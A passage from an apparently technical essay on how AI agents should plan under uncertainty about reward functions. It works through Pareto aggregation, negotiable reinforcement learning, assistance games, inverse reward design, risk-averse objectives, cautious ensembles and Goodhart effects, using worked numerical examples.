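compared with 0 for leaving the will sealed. Unequal weights don't give the agent a reason to read the will either. If Ruth's weight were 0.9 and the agent were free to ignore the will, it would give her the estate whatever the will said, for a value of 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.7. With fixed weights, the name in the will never affects which act is best.

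### Weights that depend on the state

The executor's value also comes from a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the state of the world. Let C_R(s) again be 1 if R is the correct function in state s and 0 otherwise. The two objectives are

$$\text{Guardian: }\sum_s P(s)\sum_R w_R\,R\big(h(\pi,s)\big)$$

$$\text{Executor: }\sum_s P(s)\sum_R C_R(s)\,R\big(h(\pi,s)\big).$$

If the will names Ruth, the executor gives her a weight of 1 and Simon a weight of 0. If it names Simon, the weights are reversed. Each heir's weight averages one half over the two states, but using that average in both states would change the value of carrying out the will from 1 to −½.

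An agent that maximises the correct function therefore rejects the ex ante Pareto principle as a rule for its candidate functions. The executor gives a score of 1 to carrying out the will and 0 to leaving it sealed. Fixed weights on the heirs could reproduce those scores only if each weight were −1, but then giving the estate to the wrong heir would also score 1, whereas the executor scores it at −2.

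The executor can reject the principle without being inconsistent, because the executor still maximises the expectation of a single score for each outcome in each state. The principle is a claim about how to treat people. Its appeal depends on each expectation belonging to someone whose interests matter, and an incorrect hypothesis about what a robot's owner wants has no interests.

The executor does satisfy a Pareto principle for matched expectations. Ruth and Simon would both say "open it" if each were asked what they would prefer supposing that the will names them. This is the question that matters to the executor, who has to serve the named heir.

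### When people agree for conflicting reasons

Economists and philosophers also object to the ex ante Pareto principle on the grounds that people sometimes agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs. Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group dislikes the country's old way of life and expects the bridge to end it, while the other values that way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it.

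Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to fund the bridge. The organisation needs reasons for its decision and can take them only from the people concerned, whose reasons conflict. It might still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with one group.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, also argue that a Pareto condition is not compelling if it covers every unanimous choice. In an earlier version, they restrict the condition to choices that involve only identical beliefs. Society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities.

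Ruth and Simon meet this restriction because they both give each name a probability of one half. The objection about conflicting beliefs therefore gives a guardian no reason to overrule them. The executor overrules them because the executor's duty is to only one of them.

Mongin's own objection is broader, because he thinks agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain, if people want the same thing for opposite reasons. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both accept the bridge. By this standard, Ruth and Simon's agreement is also spurious, since each heir fears the result that the other hopes for. But a guardian who gave them equal weight would still leave the will sealed, because carrying it out leaves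 the heirs worse off by a combined 1 whichever name it contains.

Shared probabilities can also hide information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls, and neither sees the other's draw. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls they drew is more likely to be odd or even. If one ball in ten is white, someone who drew a white ball gives "odd" a probability of 0.9, and someone who drew a black ball gives it 0.1. If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

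*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the restricted Pareto condition can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. Before relying on the heirs' agreement, a guardian should therefore ask whether either heir knows something about the will that the other doesn't.

### When each heir expects to be named

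The heirs' wishes reverse if each is confident of being the one named. An heir who assigns probability r to being named expects 1 · r − 2(1 − r) = 3r − 2 from carrying out the will. If Ruth and Simon are each 90% sure of being named, each expects 0.7, so both want the executor to open the will.

They now agree with the executor, but their agreement is spurious. The will names only one heir, so their two probabilities of 0.9 cannot both be accurate. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident.

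Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates the two kinds of agreement. Besides unanimity, the test requires that there be a single belief that would justify everyone's preference if they all held it. Suppose Ruth and Simon both assigned probability q to the will naming Ruth. Ruth would want to open the will only if q were above two thirds, and Simon only if q were below one third, so no shared belief could justify their agreement to open it. Their earlier agreement to leave it sealed passes the test, because q = ½ justifies it for both.

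*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a similar "belief-proof" condition, which restricts unanimity to beliefs that society considers reasonable. Under either condition, a guardian does not have to follow the confident heirs' agreement to open the will.

### Policies that settle bets

Some work on shared AI systems instead keeps the Pareto principle even when beliefs differ. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly own a machine and must agree on its policy in advance. Each judges the policy by its own beliefs and utility function.

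In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

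No robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights can follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot divides the cake equally whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. At the boundaries, it may do either, but Critch shows that every fixed-weight policy is worse than the bet for at least one person.

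In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, presented the result as a framework for building such agents. Their theorem covers two principals with different beliefs who know each other's beliefs and the agent's policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, such that after each history hᵢ the agent chooses an action that maximises

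$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} w_j\,P_j(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_j[U_j\mid h_i,a_i].$$

Strictly, a Pareto-optimal policy has to meet this condition only after histories it can produce. P_j(o_{≤i} | a_{<i}) is the probability that principal j's beliefs assigned in advance to the agent's observations so far, given its actions, and E_j is the expectation under the same beliefs. An agent that follows the rule therefore shifts its priorities towards whichever principal predicted its observations better. If both principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's theorem follows.

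The proof treats the two principals' views as two possible worlds. In world i, principal i's beliefs are true and the agent should maximise Uᵢ. A hidden coin toss selects world 1 with probability w₁ and world 2 with probability w₂. A policy's expected utility in this combined problem is the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, so the agent can solve the problem by ordinary planning. As the agent observes more, it updates its probability for each world by Bayes' rule and uses these probabilities as its new weights.

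Suppose Ruth and Simon are each 90% sure of being named and start with equal weights. If the will names Ruth, the agent scores carrying it out at

$$\tfrac12(0.9)(1)+\tfrac12(0.1)(-2)=0.35$$

and doing nothing at 0, so it carries out the will. If both heirs had given each name a probability of one half, the score would be ½ · ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ · (−2) = −¼, and the agent would do nothing.

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem on a grid with two goals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In one test, moves always succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Principal 1 had assigned those eight successes a probability of 1 and principal 2 had assigned them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so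 principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In another test, moves could fail, and the agent's first move did. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so it immediately lost all influence.

The researchers also simulated the losing principal's expected reward at each point. Principal 2's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2. A principal in this position may want to leave the arrangement, so the policy is useful only if both principals will keep to it after one of them has lost.

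The theorem also doesn't set the initial weights. Critch points out that maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other's is Pareto optimal too, and that parties may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

Mongin's objection also applies here, since Alice and Bob agree only because their beliefs conflict. Critch's aim is partly practical, because two countries that cannot agree on a policy for a shared system may race to build separate ones. Mongin distinguishes a decision that is legitimate because people made it from a preference that an observer ought to endorse. Alice and Bob's agreement could make the robot's policy legitimate as a contract without being evidence that the policy is good for them.

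### The same formula without a disagreement

The executor's objective is a special case of the one in this theorem. Each candidate reward function R corresponds to an imaginary party who wants to maximise R, is certain that R is correct, and otherwise shares the agent's beliefs. This party's expected score is the matched expectation M_R. If each party's weight is p_R, the prior probability that its R is correct, the weighted sum of these expectations is the value of the policy, so maximising that value is the same as serving these parties with those weights. As the agent observes more, it learns which function is correct in the ordinary way, with each party's weight changing in proportion to how well "R is correct" predicted the observations.

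Desai and colleagues reach the same connection by starting from several parties' interests. In their combined problem, the agent's probability for each world is also its probability that the corresponding utility function is "correct". Critch warns that the hidden variable behind this is "merely a fiction", because it ties facts about how the world works to facts about what the agent ought to do. For example, seeing a red cake is not evidence that Alice deserves it.

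The executor will observe the name in the will, and that name determines whom to serve. The executor can therefore use this formula whether or not the heirs disagree, and should open the will even if each heir thinks they have only an even chance of being named.

### When the agent is unsure whose interests count

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether it is an executor or a guardian. Suppose it is unclear whether the will is legally binding. If it is, only the named heir's interests count, and if it isn't, both heirs count equally. Let m be the probability that the will is binding. If the guardian's score is the average of the heirs' utilities, carrying out the will has a value of

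$$m\cdot 1+(1-m)(-\tfrac12)=\frac{3m-1}{2},$$

so it is better than doing nothing when m is above one third. If the guardian's score is the sum of the heirs' utilities instead, the −½ becomes −1 and m has to be above one half. The choice between a sum and an average made no difference to the guardian alone, but here it sets the exchange rate between two views of the agent's duty, which is the common-scale problem again.

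The agent could also ask a lawyer. With m = ½ and the averaged score, carrying out the will without asking is worth 0.25. Asking first is worth 0.5, because the agent gains 1 if the will is binding and does nothing if it isn't.

Both kinds of uncertainty fit into one formula, in which w_i(s) is how much party i's interests count in state s:

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_i w_i(s)\,U_i\big(h(\pi,s)\big).$$

The guardian's weights are the same in every state, while the executor's switch between 1 and 0 from state to state. As with uncertain reward functions, the agent can use average weights if the weights are independent of everything it observes or brings about, and the ex ante Pareto principle then holds again. The doctor who split her medicine between a human and a chimpanzee could use average weights because she could not find out whether the chimpanzee's welfare counted.

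A robot may also serve several people and be unsure what each of them wants. Suppose two residents of a house always want the same job done, and the robot considers cooking and washing equally likely. Each resident has two candidate reward functions, with the scores from Armstrong's example. Asking which job they want and then doing it has a fixed-reward expectation of −½ on all four functions, so doing nothing has expected dominance. But if the robot asks, each resident expects a score of 1 on the function that correctly describes their wishes. The robot should calculate this expectation for each person before applying the Pareto principle, and then both residents favour asking.

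The opposite mistake is to treat the conflicting interests of different people as competing hypotheses about one goal. If one resident wants a meal and the other wants clean floors, a robot might take their requests as unreliable reports of a single household goal and try to work out which is correct. With the same scores, one resident would gain 1 and the other would lose 2, but the robot would count this as a success because it had maximised the "correct" function.

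## What do planning methods for uncertain reward functions compare?

Researchers have developed several methods for planning with an uncertain reward function. To choose Armstrong's check-first policy, an agent using one of these methods must plan for what it will learn while acting. It must also score each candidate reward function over the histories it expects if that function is correct. Most of the methods omit at least one of these steps.

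Many of them model the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. A policy then determines how often the agent should expect to take each action in each situation. If u_π is the list of these frequencies and r lists the corresponding rewards, the policy's expected total reward is

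$$\rho(\pi,r)=r\cdot u_\pi.$$

When there are several candidate reward functions, the agent multiplies the same frequencies, u_π, by each one. Each result is a fixed-reward expectation because u_π does not depend on which function is correct.

In Armstrong's example, this means treating the check's answer as unrelated to the correct function, so the check-first policy's ρ is again −½ on both functions.

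### Planning with the mean reward function

The simplest method is to maximise the average of ρ over the posterior, which is the agent's probability distribution over reward functions after it has updated on the evidence. This is the same as planning with a single function, the posterior mean:

$$\max_\pi E_R[\rho(\pi,R)]=\max_\pi \rho(\pi,E[R]).$$

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this method. A designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment. The robot infers which true reward functions could explain all of them, then plans with their mean. In Armstrong's example, the mean is ½R₀ + ½R₁, so the robot does nothing.

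That is the right choice for a robot with nothing more to learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a robot that first learns from a person and then acts alone. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless rejects the method because it would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". This objection holds only if the robot has stopped learning, because a robot that can still learn has a reason to check when it plans for how the mean will change.

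*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that cannot see their reward directly. Replacing the true reward with its expected value, given what the agent knows, doesn't change any policy's expected utility, but it does change the agent's regret, which compares the agent with one that knew the truth from the start. In Armstrong's example, an agent that doesn't check which function is correct does nothing, and scores 1 less than an agent that maximises the correct function. But if both agents are scored on ½R₀ + ½R₁, the agent that knows the correct function also does nothing, and the regret is zero. Someone who measured regret this way would see no benefit in finding out which function was correct.

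### Planning to learn

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, makes learning part of the plan. A person knows the parameter θ that determines the reward function, and the robot knows only a prior over θ. Both receive the reward that the correct function gives. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, that maximises

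$$E_{\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a^H_t and a^R_t are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The person's actions can depend on θ, so the histories also depend on θ. The formula therefore calculates the expected reward for each θ using the histories expected under that same θ, then averages the results. In Armstrong's example, the person indicates the correct function and the robot maximises it, which gives a value of 1. The robot cannot change θ, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

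The person may also give up reward to teach the robot. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, then the robot sees them and makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

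Such plans take a lot of computation. The planner has to choose both an action for the robot and a rule for what the person would do under each candidate function. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of functions. If the person has two possible answers and there are ten candidate functions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules for each robot action. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), later research made the problem exponentially easier, but a robot still cannot solve it while acting. That paper looks for simpler strategies that a robot can compute in time.

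An agent can also plan to learn by experiment. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a machine that shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see its work, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. The machine has to open the shutter sometimes to learn which levers work, but keep it closed most of the time.

### Planning for the worst case

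Inverse reward design takes the function a designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted. Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour on the training maps:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,E[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w]\big).$$

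The features φ(ξ) record, for example, how much grass the path ξ crosses, and the weights w* are the true rewards for those features. The designer's weights are w̃, and a higher β means a more reliable designer. No path on the training maps crosses lava, so the written function provides no evidence about lava's true weight, and the robot remains uncertain about it.

The robot then samples weights from its posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case score:

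$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

In tests on maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided lava better than one that took the designer's function literally. In Armstrong's example, the robot would do nothing, because maximising either function scores −2 on the other. Like an agent that acts on its current mean function, it would use an answer it already had but wouldn't plan to get one.

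The robot can also take the lowest candidate score separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unknown terrains, and one candidate scores them −5 and +5 while another scores them +5 and −5. The whole path scores 0 under both candidates, but its step-by-step worst case is −10. The step-by-step version worked better in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a small sample of functions is more likely to include a bad score for each dangerous terrain than to include a single function that scores them all badly.

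Like other maxmin rules, both versions depend on each reward function's zero point. Of the several reference points the researchers compared, the average features of the training behaviour worked best. They also point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) start from the same inference.

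Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret. Their agent solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{r}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\rho(\pi',r)-\rho(\pi,r)\Big],$$

where r ranges over every reward function that fits what the user has said so far. If the agent calculates ρ with a single list of frequencies, doing nothing in Armstrong's example has a maximum regret of 1 and checking first has 1 − (−½) = 3/2. It therefore does nothing.

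But Regan and Boutilier also let the system question the user separately from its plan. A typical question is whether the reward for an action is at least some number, and the system uses regret to decide what to ask. If R₀ and R₁ are the only candidates, asking whether maximising R₀ scores at least 0 would identify the correct one and reduce the maximum regret from 1 to 0. Under this objective, the question is therefore worth asking separately, even though it is not worth including as a step in the plan. Regan and Boutilier note that their agent faces no trade-off between exploring and earning reward, because it can ask about any action without first performing it.

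Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine average and worst-case performance:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda E[\rho(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)].$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is roughly the average over the worst outcomes, whose total probability is 1 − α. With α = 0.95, these are the worst 5%. The agent plans with only the mean at λ = 1 and only CVaR at λ = 0. In Armstrong's example, the check-first policy scores −½ on both reward functions, so its mean and CVaR are both −½. The agent chooses to do nothing, whatever the value of λ.

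In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, a factory can replace parts in ageing machines or leave them alone. Leaving them alone is cheap on average but could be very expensive. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, the agent never replaced parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of ageing and always in the fourth.

In a second experiment, the agent saw one demonstration that avoided red cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. One version of the method compared each policy's reward with the demonstrator's. It avoided red completely at λ = 0 and took more shortcuts as λ rose. Both versions outperformed two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one fully adversarial. The calculation is a linear programme, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts it to continuous problems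 with unknown dynamics.

In Brown and colleagues' model, the factory's policy depends only on the age of each machine. A real factory that could see its repair bills might let a few machines age, find out how much neglect costs, and then decide what to do with the others. The model doesn't include that plan, which is the factory's equivalent of checking first.

### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could work out for itself which actions were cautious. They trained an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, starting each from different random settings and giving it the same data in a different order. The networks' predictions should be similar for familiar cases and vary more for new ones, so they can stand in for a posterior.

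To choose a policy, the agent repeatedly samples N networks, finds the k that give its current policy the lowest scores, and shifts towards actions that do better on the average of those k. It approximately maximises

$$E\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho(\pi,R_{(i)})\Big],$$

where R₍₁₎ to R₍N₎ are the sampled functions, ordered from the policy's lowest score to its highest. When k = N, this is the ordinary mean. The most cautious version in the experiments was 1-of-20.

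In the first task, the agent learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the right digit scored 1, a wrong digit scored 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always scored 0.25. The agent then saw pictures of clothing or handwritten letters. The early version of the paper, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), explains that pessimism favours the help action here because the networks' reward predictions match for that action and differ for the others.

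For example, suppose 40% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a shoe a 3, and the rest are split equally among six other digits. Calling it a 3 has a mean reward of 0.4, so an agent using the mean would choose 3. But in a sample of 20 networks, at least one will almost certainly predict a reward of 0 for that answer. Guessing evenly among all seven digits guarantees an expected reward of only 1/7, so the 1-of-20 agent asks for help.

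When the 1-of-20 agent computed a single policy for all the clothing images, it asked for help on 29% of them. When it computed a policy for each image separately, so that the worst networks could differ each time, the rate rose to 89% for clothing and 68% for letters. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of an ordinary agent that maximised a single network's predictions. All the policies still labelled 96.9% to 99.4% of the familiar digits correctly, so the requests for help were mostly confined to new images.

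The second task had no help action. Naming digit a scored a + 1 if it was right and −(a + 2)/9 if it was wrong. With ten equally likely digits, every guess has the same expected score:

$$\frac{1}{10}(a+1)-\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{a+2}{9}=-\frac{1}{10}.$$

Low digits are safer because a 0 risks 2/9 to gain 1, while a 9 risks 11/9 to gain 10. The more cautious agents chose lower digits on unfamiliar images. In a third task, asking for help scored 1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 otherwise. The more cautious agents asked for help more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

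Caution also depended on the amount of training data. With 1% of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, making the agent more pessimistic did not make it ask for help, because the networks had not learned that asking for help always gave the same reward. With 10% of the images, pessimism had an even stronger effect than with all of them.

The last task was a driving game. The agent scored 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the researchers put them on the road, the ordinary agents almost always kept driving at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also prove that their algorithm approaches the best k-of-N policy in tasks with no fixed end if the agent knows how its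 actions change its situation. The test problems are small, and the current method has to evaluate each policy exactly to find the worst reward functions.

### When pessimism discourages useful questions

The help action gives the agent 0.25 but no information, so it resembles the idle policy more than a check. Mohammedalamen and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a well-known puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent can listen before opening one. Listening reduces that agent's uncertainty, but their agent cannot reduce its uncertainty about rewards after training. A worst-case objective therefore doesn't undervalue any source of information here, although it may still be too cautious.

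The objective can lead the agent to choose a worse option when help includes an answer. Suppose ten labels are equally likely, and the agent can ask for the right one, which lowers its score by 0.1. Asking and then using the answer scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the safe option scores 0.25. But if the agent treats the answer as unrelated to the reward function, the answer matches each candidate only one time in ten. Asking then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 on every candidate, so the agent takes the safe option.

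Using separate frequencies for each candidate reward function fixes this. R · u_{π,R} replaces R · u_π, where u_{π,R} is the frequencies the agent expects under policy π if R is correct. In Armstrong's example, this reverses the choice under every objective.

| Objective | Do nothing | Check first, same frequencies | Check first, separate frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | −½ | 1 |
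| Worst case | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| Average and CVaR, any λ | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| k-of-N, any k | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 1 | 3/2 | 0 |

Using separate frequencies makes planning harder, because the policy has to remember what the agent has heard and cover every possible sequence of answers.

The same issue could arise in training language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, but could instead train several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation without saying whether it is for a child or an economist. One reward model scores a simple explanation at 1 and a technical one at −2, the other does the reverse, and both score a vague answer at 0. If neither model's scores depend on the user's reply to a clarifying question, the vague answer still has the highest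 minimum score after the user replies. If both models' scores depend on the reply, both will score the explanation the user needs at 1, so asking first will score 1.

### When the correct function is not among the candidates

A reliable way to choose between R₀ and R₁ is no protection if neither is correct. Suppose there is a probability e that the true function is a third one, R₂, on which maximising either R₀ or R₁ scores −10 and doing nothing scores 0. The check still names R₀ or R₁, and the agent acts on the answer. The true value of checking first is then

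$$(1-e)\cdot1+e\cdot(-10)=1-11e,$$

which is below 0 if e is more than 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that considers only R₀ and R₁ will calculate a value of 1 regardless. The pessimistic agents that refuse to check would do better here, but only by luck, since R₂ could equally have penalised doing nothing.

More evidence may make the agent more confident without making it right. Suppose each of ten independent observations has probability 0.02 under R₀ and 0.01 under R₁. An agent that starts from even odds ends up about 99.9% sure of R₀, because the data are 2¹⁰ times more probable under R₀ than under R₁. But the data are very improbable under R₀ too. The posterior alone doesn't reveal this warning sign, but the agent could notice it by also checking how probable the observations are under its best candidate.

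Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect inverse reward design to work only if the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true function. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would represent what the designer wanted.

Watching people may not reveal the missing function either. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a person's behaviour does not uniquely determine their reward function and way of planning, even if an observer sees what they would do in many environments. For instance, someone who perfectly maximises R makes the same choices as someone who perfectly minimises −R. An agent that assumes the wrong way of planning can therefore become certain of the wrong function.

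Ensembles can fail in a similar way, because their members may all make the same mistake. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' letter experiment, the 1-of-20 agent tended not to ask for help with letters that looked like digits, such as o, s and i. If every network treats an "o" as a zero, that answer is correct under every sampled reward function, so choosing the most pessimistic one doesn't help.

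One response is to consider a much wider set of functions. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a paper for a 2024 conference, assumes that the true function lies within a known angle of the one used in training, when both are represented as directions in the space of visit frequencies. Training starts by moving the policy in roughly the direction of the training function, but limits on what the agent can do gradually turn it away from that direction. If the known angle is 30 degrees, a policy moving more than 60 degrees away from the training function could be moving more than 90 degrees away from the true one, which would lower the true reward. The algorithm stops training before that can happen.

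The post acknowledges that stopping early can lose a lot of reward. One commenter suspected that training would stop too early to be useful. In a video game where the training function rewards moving right, the true function might reward falling into a pit, so the agent would have to stop before it learned to jump. Another commenter replied that a limit on the angle between the two functions can exclude true functions this different from the training function.

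A more serious objection in the comments is that the limit itself may be wrong. If the training function is within ε of the true function everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true reward. But the usual failures happen because the two functions diverge in unfamiliar conditions. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began farming snakes, and the number of dead snakes stopped measuring what the British wanted. One of the researchers replied that their angle weights all situations and actions equally, so it can be large even when two functions agree about ordinary behaviour. That makes the measure more suitable, but it also leaves a designer who has seen only ordinary behaviour with little basis for choosing the limit.
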